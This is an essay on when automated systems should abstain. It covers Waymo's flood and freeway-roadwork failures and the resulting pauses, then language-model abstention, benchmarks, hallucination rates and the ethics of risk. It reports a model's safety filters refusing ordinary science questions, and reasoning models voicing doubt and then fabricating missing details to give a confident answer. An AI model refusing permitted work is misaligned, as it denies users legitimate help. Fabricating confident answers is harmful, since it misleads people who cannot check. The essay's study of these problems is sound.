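Waymo already had a way to avoid driving in floods. On December 25, 2025, five days after the power cut, it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash flood warning and resumed later, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Suspending service this way works if the warning comes before the flooding and the cars can handle any flooding it doesn't cover.

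On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The flood swept the car into a creek. The report describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" in such cases on faster roads.

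The car had therefore detected the condition but had no rule that would make it stop. Slowing down gives little protection against deep water, since the National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars. Waymo may have been trying to avoid needless stops in fast traffic, because most water on roads is shallow and slowing is a sensible response to a puddle. But if driving into a deep flood does 50 times as much harm as stopping for no reason, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 2%.

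Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day. It used weather-based controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all the cars and can change them remotely, so a recall doesn't require taking them to a dealer. The new limits were only an interim remedy. In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

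On May 20, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. The next day the company suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April, so Waymo was now out of service in five of its 11 cities. According to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Waymo said the water came before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, which the company uses to guide its plans.

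According to the recall filing, Waymo had restricted where its cars could go but had not yet changed how they responded to water, though The Next Web called this the failure of a software patch. The restriction depended partly on a weather alert, which came late. The restriction was also written for faster roads, so it might not have covered a street in Midtown Atlanta even if the alert had arrived in time. A car whose abstention rule relies on an outside signal still needs a safe response for when that signal fails.

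The cars themselves could also provide warnings. The San Antonio car detected the flood, and an operator could use a single detection like that to close the road to the rest of its fleet within seconds. The first car would still have to stop in time, and some detections would be false alarms. But closing one street for ten minutes would disrupt service far less than suspending it across a city.

Both cars were empty and nobody was hurt, so these two events are poor evidence of how often floods would injure passengers. An empty car also has no passenger who needs another way to travel, so keeping it parked does little more than make the next rider wait longer. An operator can therefore withdraw empty cars at a much lower risk of flooding than it would need to justify cancelling trips.

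Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on November 18, but some of its cars still got stuck in the water. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several held up traffic. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in the online incident registry The Machine Record, places one at a flooded intersection and another, disabled, on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It stopped the service at around 11 a.m.

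It's unclear from these accounts whether the cars drove into deep water or stopped because of it. A car that blocks an intersection because it won't enter a flood is doing what the San Antonio car should have done, even if it looks broken to the drivers behind it. In that case, the remaining problem is keeping cars away from flooded streets.

Waymo began its next pause before the storm, closing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23. It cited forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official safety advice. San Francisco's officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so some of the canceled trips probably shouldn't have happened anyway. But ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the mayor, Daniel Lurie, advising people to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, because the highest tides were due on Tuesday and Wednesday.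 Closing early made it less likely that water would trap a car, but it also removed the taxis on a day the city considered suitable for travel.

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo's cars began having trouble with freeway roadworks at about the same time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, lists 13 cases in the spring. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

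The filing gives two possible causes for the Bay Area cases. The cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. These causes need different fixes, because better recognition would not help a car that detects the closed lane but enters it anyway to avoid a vehicle beside it.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April cases until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. It restricted freeway driving again on May 19, the day after the Bay Area cases. One rider wrote online that a car had "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it, according to The Next Web. Waymo did not comment on that ride, but said it was evaluating how its cars performed around roadworks.

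Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and this time it changed the driving software. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began returning to freeways on June 25, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29.

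The fix failed on November 5, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 moved to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

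On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The agency found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). It noted that the latest cases came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The order became public on November 17, and Waymo extended the pause to every market where it offered freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of these markets: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

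According to Potter, Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, that it took public feedback seriously, and that these were "largely isolated incidents". It also said it was working with the DMV and other officials to return to freeways. In earlier disputes, Waymo has pointed to its low overall crash rate, but that comparison excludes freeways.

The absence of injuries is relevant, but three cars are too few to show that entering a work zone is safe. The word "isolated" is harder to accept. The 13 spring cases happened on only three dates, which is a sign of a failure regime rather than 13 independent mistakes. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the error until someone closes the road to them or changes the software.

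The June update may still have helped. Waymo had 13 known incursions in less than six weeks in the spring, even with freeway restrictions for part of that time. The DMV cited three in the 19 weeks after the cars began to return. If the cars drove as much on freeways in both periods, and no other cases went unreported, the rate fell by more than 90%. Neither assumption is certain, and the recall filing omits how many closures the cars passed correctly. Even a drop that large may not be enough, because the people at risk are working on foot beside the lane.

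California could have restricted Waymo more broadly. In October 2023, the DMV suspended all the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The state barred Waymo from only one type of road, which preserves the benefit on surface streets, where the evidence for Waymo's safety is strong.

Even so, the order is much wider than the problem it addresses. The cars have trouble with roadworks and emergency vehicles, but the order covers every mile of freeway, including those with neither. A narrower rule would need the cars to recognize these conditions reliably, which they had failed to do. Being on a freeway is a crude substitute, but a car can always recognize it. Lists of planned closures could help, but crews can move cones, and a crash can close a lane without notice.

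The effect of a rule this broad on safety depends on how well the system drives on the rest of the freeway. If 2% of freeway trips meet roadworks, a complete ban prevents harm overall only if the extra harm per trip there is more than 49 times the benefit per trip elsewhere. A ban this broad would be difficult to justify on surface streets, where Waymo's measured advantage is large. The DMV's freeway order is easier to defend because nobody knows yet whether Waymo has an advantage there. If it has none, the ban makes trips slower without making them less safe.

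Before it lifts the freeway order, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no timetable. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. The company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Gathering proof on the road could take a while, because the cars might have to pass thousands of closures without an error. Staged closures and simulations would be quicker, but they would be useful as proof only if they resembled real closures closely enough.

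### Who makes the trip instead

When Waymo doesn't offer a freeway ride, many riders can still take a Waymo on surface streets, where its safety record is much better known. The trip takes longer, and some riders will instead choose a human driver on the freeway, where people crash less than they do in the city. Both alternatives are fairly safe, so riders may lose mainly time when a driverless taxi avoids freeways.

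A storm pause is different because it stops the whole service. In May, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week, an average of about 6,500 a day for each of its 11 cities. During a pause, some people would cancel or take a train, but many would presumably find a human driver on the same wet streets. Support agents also can't send a replacement Waymo as they normally could, so a rider whose trip ends halfway may be left waiting in the rain.

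Little is known about how dangerous those human-driven trips are. Waymo (2019) cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of crashes, but this isn't a crash rate because it doesn't account for how much people drive in such weather. Even a good estimate of the risk in bad weather generally would be of little use for judging the risk during an hour of street flooding.

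People also drive into floods, and the National Weather Service says more than half of flood drownings in the United States happen this way. A person might turn back from a flooded street that a Waymo would enter, or might drive around a barrier where a Waymo would stop. Nobody has published a comparison of human drivers and Waymos on flooded streets, so it isn't clear that suspending the service during a flood prevents injuries overall. The suspension does keep empty cars from being swept away or blocking the road, and it frees remote staff to help the cars still carrying passengers.

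With such thin evidence, a short pause after a repeated and unexplained failure seems right, since a few days of canceled trips probably do limited harm. A permanent pause would be harder to justify. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was responsible in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because everyone else does.

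Always pausing before rain also keeps the operator from gaining experience with flooded streets. Smith expects Waymo to need much more driving in such conditions, perhaps with a person supervising or at the controls. Specialists could follow the usual routes in heavy rain without passengers, and Waymo could count how often they had to intervene. Comparing that with human drivers would require crash records and traffic counts for the same streets during the same storms.

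## When should a language model say that it does not know?

A driverless taxi that abstains by stopping can block a road, but a language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". The person who asked is still left without an answer, and may then search the web, ask someone else, guess or give up.

Models also decline requests that look harmful, whether or not they know the answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safety filters that can pass a flagged question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that this happened in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the older model filled in, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The older model therefore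 correctly answered more than a third of the test, so Fable 5 can hardly have refused those questions because they were too difficult.

Whether a model should abstain out of uncertainty depends on how likely its answer is to be wrong, so a model that learns more should abstain less. This differs from refusing a harmful request, where the concern is what someone might do with a correct answer.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

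In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such plausible falsehoods, called *hallucinations*, to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, appear in that text only once, and the model can't work them out from any pattern. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A developer could therefore predict, before running any test, that the model will be unreliable on rarely mentioned facts.

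Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But developers judge their models largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better even when $p$ is 1%. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a fabrication.

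They propose that each question's instructions state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. A wrong answer costs 1 point when the threshold is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule again, with a rejection cost of $1-t$, and it too ignores how good the fallback is.

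Some older tests already penalized errors without telling the model the size of the penalty. A model that answers whenever it is 60% confident will do well if an error loses one point and badly if it loses nine, so no realistic model can be the best under every hidden penalty. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, a single model could be the best at every threshold, and testers could check whether it abstains more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to mainstream tests, such as those for programming, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other ranking rewards guessing.

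The argument shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from that incentive, because the researchers didn't train a model under the new scoring.

### A quiz with one weak category

Suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions and gets 90 right, including only four of the ten about local history. If it abstains on local history, it gets 86 right and 4 wrong, and leaves 10 blank. Its errors fall from 10% to 4% of all questions, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The table shows its average score per question under different penalties.

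| Points lost per wrong answer | Implied threshold | Answers everything | Abstains on local history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Abstaining gives up four right answers to avoid six wrong ones, so it looks like a decline in quality under right-or-wrong grading. Abstaining and answering score the same when a wrong answer loses two-thirds of a point. Abstaining scores slightly higher when the penalty is one point, and its advantage grows as the penalty increases.

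Abstaining on the whole category is crude if the model can tell which of its guesses are more likely to be right. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right on each of five local history questions and a 10% chance on each of the other five. If each error loses one point, it should answer only the first five, which raises its expected score from 0.82 to 0.84.

These scores leave out what happens to the questions the model leaves blank. If people look up the ten local history questions and get seven right, the total rises to 93 right answers, more than the model got alone. If they can only guess and get two right, the total is 88 right and 12 wrong, which is worse than letting the model answer everything. But a person who guesses at least knows it was a guess, and may rely on it more cautiously than on a fluent answer from a machine.

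### Questions without a definite answer

Sometimes no fallback could answer the question either. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false assumption or ask for an opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out essential background or are unclear about what the person wants. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not give the dog's weight. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

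One study tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. The rate ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones from the same family. Abstaining when a question did have an answer was much less common.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. Their written reasoning often included doubts, but they then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning generally improved their accuracy on reasoning problems and made them abstain less. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution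 without stating this in their answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one small model after successive stages of training. The stage that rewarded it for verifiably correct answers made it abstain less often, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. This is more direct evidence for their argument than a survey of tests, although it comes from one family of models.

The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are well out of date, so its figures are poor evidence of how often current models abstain. Another language model decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

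### Error rates of current models

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of difficult factual questions that do have answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models can't search the web and are told to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 50% threshold.

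When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference in scores.

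The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't get right. This rate is easy to mistake for the chance that an answer is wrong. The last column of the table estimates that chance, leaving out partly right answers. Several of the percentages are calculated from other published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Chance that an answer is wrong |
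|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, but the answers each model gave were about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku declined to answer much more often, and it also could answer far fewer questions correctly. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. This tiny model presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, which would have been most of the test.

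Comparing the two 2026 models is more useful. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of three points per error, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. That comparison may be unfair to Fable 5.1, because the instructions didn't mention a penalty and it might have declined to answer more often if they had.

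A model can become more accurate without becoming more useful to someone who can't check its answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of the original questions, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score didn't change. It attempted 93.4% of the questions.

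The incentives are starting to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the company's general ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate 5%. Under that formula, a model that is right on 60% of questions and has a hallucination rate of 10% gains from another guess only if its chance of being right is more than about 59%. But another 10% of the ranking comes from a test that gives no credit for abstaining, so a developer still gains on that test by having its model guess.

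These error rates don't apply directly to a chatbot that can search the web. A chatbot that detects its own uncertainty can look up the answer before replying. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge but few hallucinations may suit this use. But a search can fail or return a poor source, and the model must then either answer or abstain.

### Mistakes on easy questions

A model's failures on difficult facts are fairly predictable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across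 repeated tries and variants.

Scattered mistakes could explain most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The five models also got at least one try right in every family, so the test had no type of question that they always failed. If most of the errors are scattered, a developer can't prevent them with a list of questions to decline.

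Pictures may be an exception, since errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Whether pictures are a failure regime depends on how many of the questions involve them. Even if they are, the models would probably still be right on most such questions. If a model suggests checking its answer, someone who can see the picture could count the mugs in a few seconds, but a blind person who relies on the model to describe the picture could not.

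### Teaching a model to abstain

One way to get a model to abstain is to include "I don't know" among the answers it learns to give. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) trains models that choose from a list of options instead of writing text, and for factual questions the list includes "I don't know". The models learn mainly from the answers of other models, called teachers, but the confidence of the model being trained determines when it abstains.

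If a model learned when to abstain by copying its teacher, it would abstain on whatever the teacher didn't know. A small model might then try to answer a question on Byzantine tax law that only its teacher could answer, and decline a question that it could have answered itself.

The GLiDE model that ranked first on a public index of such systems in October 2026 had an average gap of 2.0 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. That is very good, but an average can hide poor performance in a rare category, as in the glare example.

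Teaching a model new facts can also undo some of this training. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that training a model on information it didn't already have could reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later.

Instructions are an easier method. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a general instruction that made models abstain more often when they should. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but an operator could use it immediately with a model that someone else has trained.

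### Asking for a confidence level

A user or a program can also accept an answer only if the model's stated confidence is above a threshold, but on hard questions stated confidence has often been far too high. An encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, reproduces figures from May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 46% of the questions with a calibration error of 51%, roughly what we would expect if its stated confidence were almost 100% on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro was right on 44%, with an error of 38%.

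Those figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use. The test's makers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed, so it contains many questions that a model is likely to get wrong without detecting the error. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table. Still, a warning would be most useful on hard questions.

### Asking the same question several times

A program can also ask a model the same question several times and abstain if the answers disagree, as the three birthdays from Kalai's model did. This can work because a model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it, while one that is making it up may give a different answer each time. The model doesn't have to state its confidence, but five attempts take about five times as much computation as one. The method also can't catch an error that the model has learned thoroughly, such as a popular misconception,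 because the model will give the same wrong answer every time.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 real claims. Each model read evidence about a claim and could answer that the evidence supported it, refuted it, conflicted or wasn't enough to decide. A model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, gave the right verdict on 186 claims. The researchers then asked it about each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict, treating a tie as not enough evidence. That raised the total to 196.

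Using a larger model was less successful. A model from the same family that was three times the size was right on only 156 claims. The larger models in the study declined to decide far more often but were no more accurate when they did decide, so they reduced their coverage without reducing their selective risk.

A more elaborate procedure had similar trouble. Two copies of a model proposed findings with quotations from the evidence, a third checked what each quotation showed, and ordinary software turned the approved findings into a verdict. The procedure abstained on almost half of the claims and was right on between 153 and 164, depending on which models filled the roles. It was more useful when combined with a single model, because using the procedure's verdict where it reached one and the single model's answer elsewhere improved the results.

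### Checking whether the evidence is enough

Many companies use language models to answer questions from documents, such as a staff handbook or a patient's file. They can add a separate check for whether the documents contain the answer, and instruct the model to abstain if they don't. Pavlíček and colleagues tested how well models abstain without such a check by removing the relevant evidence and leaving only passages about other claims. The models, and a more elaborate procedure they also tested, still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims.

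Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model may have learned about a well-known claim in training. Pavlíček and colleagues summarize earlier research which found that models are often right even when the documents they receive are insufficient. It also found that large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient, while small models sometimes abstained or erred even when the documents were sufficient.

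A strict rule against answering without sufficient documents would block some correct answers. That seems acceptable for a question about a company's own leave policy, where what the model learned about other companies' policies is nearly useless and an employee can ask the personnel department. For a question about the boiling point of ethanol, it would make more sense for the model to answer and say that the figure isn't in the documents.

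### The cost of declining too often

A developer can always reduce wrong answers by making a model decline more, and the people who lose most are those with nowhere else to ask. Suppose people ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model has a 70% chance of being right, a right answer is worth 1 point to the person, and a wrong one costs 3. Answering is worth

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$$

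so the scoring rule says to abstain. Someone who lives near a pharmacy can ask a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, which is worth 0.8 less the trouble of going there. Someone who can safely wait until morning loses little by doing nothing. Both are better off if the model abstains. But someone who has to decide tonight, with nobody to call, might guess and be right half the time, which is worth $-1$. That person would be better off with the model's answer, poor as it is.

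The model usually can't tell which of these people is asking, but it could ask how urgent the decision is and whether a pharmacist or a telephone advice line is available. "Consult a professional" is good advice unless the person can't follow it, in which case they are left with the guess they would have made anyway.

Expressing doubt can also mislead people. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of AI fact checks in which an "unsure" verdict on a headline influenced readers. Some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy. A model that doesn't know whether two medicines interact should therefore say that they might, because a reader could take "I have no information about an interaction" as permission to combine them.

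### Partial answers

When a model can't answer a question fully, it can often give a partial answer. For the question about the dog, it could say that the dose is five milligrams per kilogram of body weight, then ask how much the dog weighs. This is more useful than "I don't know", and only the owner can supply the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response like this as abstaining, so a model can do well on their test and still be helpful.

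When the model has some information, it can give a less precise answer that is more likely to be right. It might be able to reliably date a change in the law to the 1990s but not to a specific year, or to reliably describe only three of the four steps in a repair. It can give the reliable part and identify what is missing.

Partial answers are harder to use when a program needs a single value, and they can still do harm if the missing part is essential. For example, three correct steps for repairing a gas boiler could be worse than none if the missing fourth step prevents a leak.

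Current scoring gives developers little reason to train models to hedge or ask for clarification. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out both responses. AA-Omniscience has a category for accurate answers that lack enough detail, but its net score gives them zero, the same as declining to answer. Under that scoring, a model asked for Kalai's birthday would score no higher for correctly saying that it is in the autumn than for declining to answer.

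## Does knowing about a failure create a duty to abstain?

A company can admit that its AI does badly in some condition and still defend using it everywhere. It might say that its cars will sometimes misread roadworks but will injure far fewer people than human drivers would. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used a similar overall test in 2017. According to a summary of the commission's report by iMOVE, an Australian transport research center, automated driving is an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers.

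This *package argument* is good when nobody can separate the failures from the benefits. Suppose a vaccine prevents 1,000 deaths and causes one, through a reaction that no test can predict. Doctors should offer it to everyone, because many more people would die without it. But if a cheap test could identify the person who will react, vaccinating that person anyway would be indefensible, even though the vaccine would still save far more people than it killed.

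In the fog example, letting the AI drive every trip prevents 35 crashes per 100,000 trips compared with letting people drive them all. Leaving the foggy trips to people, if they take over calmly, prevents 39. The company can't defend the four extra crashes by pointing to the 35 it prevented, because it could have prevented all 39.

The answer therefore depends on which decisions the company groups together. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of protecting workers from radiation, which may get a different priority depending on whether officials group it with other radiation problems or with other workplace hazards. A company that makes one decision about its whole service will drive in fog, even though it would refuse foggy trips if it considered them separately. Deciding separately is better whenever the company can treat foggy trips differently from the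 rest.

### The argument from avoidability

The case for abstaining in a known failure regime can be set out in steps:

1. In this regime, the system does more harm than the fallback would, including any harm from switching.
2. The operator knows this.
3. The operator can recognize the regime in time and keep the system out of it, at little cost to the benefits elsewhere.
4. Someone who knows that one option is more harmful than another, and can take the less harmful one at little cost, ought to take it.
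5. The operator therefore ought to abstain in this regime.

The first premise often lacks evidence, as it does for Waymos on flooded streets. It can also be false even when the failure is well documented, as in the hypothetical heavy-rain case, where the fallback was even worse. The second premise raises the question of what counts as knowing.

Whether the third premise is true depends partly on the available technology. An operator that can't detect fog reliably has no easy way to avoid it. If it buys a better sensor, it may then have a duty to abstain, even though its cars' driving in fog hasn't changed. Withdrawing can also cause harm, as when stopped Waymos blocked intersections during San Francisco's power cut.

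The fourth premise is the only moral one, and it is hard to reject because it requires so little. Having already prevented hundreds of injuries does not earn a company leeway here, though the company might argue that it does. Suppose the best surgeon in a hospital operates badly after a night shift, and a rested colleague is free. The colleague should operate that morning, although the surgeon's record is an excellent reason to choose the surgeon on other days.

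The premise doesn't specify how large a cost excuses an operator. Losing a small share of its fares plainly doesn't, but losing so much money that it would have to close a service that prevents many injuries might, because it then couldn't avoid the failures without also losing the benefits. Outsiders should check any claim of such losses carefully, since the operator has a motive to exaggerate them.

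The same reasoning applies to people. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard argue that once driverless vehicles pose less risk to others than human drivers do, there is a strong moral case against driving manually. If a car should hand control to a person in fog because people drive better there, a person should presumably hand control to the car on clear days, when the car drives better.

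### Expected harm and the right not to be put at risk

One defense of the fourth premise is that people should minimize expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Minimizing expected harm means abstaining wherever the fallback is better, however good the system's average is. It therefore does not support the package argument, even though that argument also adds up harms.

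The Swedish philosopher Hansson finds comparisons of expected deaths persuasive for large numbers of similar cases. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, making belts compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. The reasoning is less compelling for a one-off choice between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 compared with 0.1), but nobody can tell beforehand which will kill fewer people. A fleet that makes hundreds of thousands of trips a week is much closer to the seat-belt case.

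Hansson objects mainly to adding up harms, because a large enough benefit to one person could then justify any risk to another. He starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override it. Requiring each risk to bring a greater benefit to the person exposed would be too strict, because a stranger's driving endangers pedestrians and usually gives them nothing. He therefore allows people to exchange risks, as we do when we accept the risks of one another's driving. In his final proposal, we may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

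This changes what a company has to justify. A highway worker could ask why a robotaxi may enter the closed lane where she is standing. The cars' low crash rate is a reason to allow them on the road, but not in her lane if the company could keep them out. However, Hansson's wording doesn't clearly support her, because a driverless service with an avoidable flaw could still work to her advantage by making her safer on the way home. To rule out the flaw, the proposal would have to require a comparison with the best version of the service available at a reasonable cost.

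A right against risk would also seem to prohibit almost everything, because most activities put someone at slight risk. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) concludes that this problem seems fatal unless someone can explain how large a risk must be before it matters. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, looks for a solution in the concept of risk, and distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. On one version of this idea, a harm is abnormal if it would need some special explanation. This might explain why failures in a known regime seem worse than scattered errors of the same frequency. If a car enters a work zone just as others with the same software did, its doing so needs no special explanation.

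### Doing harm and standing aside

These views give an operator little reason to abstain when the fallback is more dangerous, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it might provide a reason. Woollard illustrates the distinction in *The New Trolley Problem* with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In one version, Bob clears the road by pushing a boulder down a slope, where it crushes Victor, who is trapped below. In another, the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, and Bob drives on instead of blocking it with his car. In both versions Victor dies, and Bob would have died if he had saved him. Yet it seems wrong to push the boulder and permissible to drive on.

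In the heavy-rain case, a company that runs its cars causes five crashes per million miles, while a company that withdraws them allows other drivers to cause nine. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, the company might have to withdraw its cars even though more people would be hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes how Warren Quinn defends this distinction. He argued that our rights against being harmed are stronger than our rights to be helped. If others could injure us whenever they stood to gain more than we would lose, he said, our bodies wouldn't really belong to us.

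Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that the four extra crashes are just as bad for the people in them, whoever is driving. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to, finds the boy already drowning and watches him drown. The second man only allows a death but seems no better. Jonathan Bennett suggested that killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid than letting someone die. If so, the argument from avoidability already covers what matters. Quinn answered that blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm, so the two men can be equally bad even if killing is generally harder to justify.

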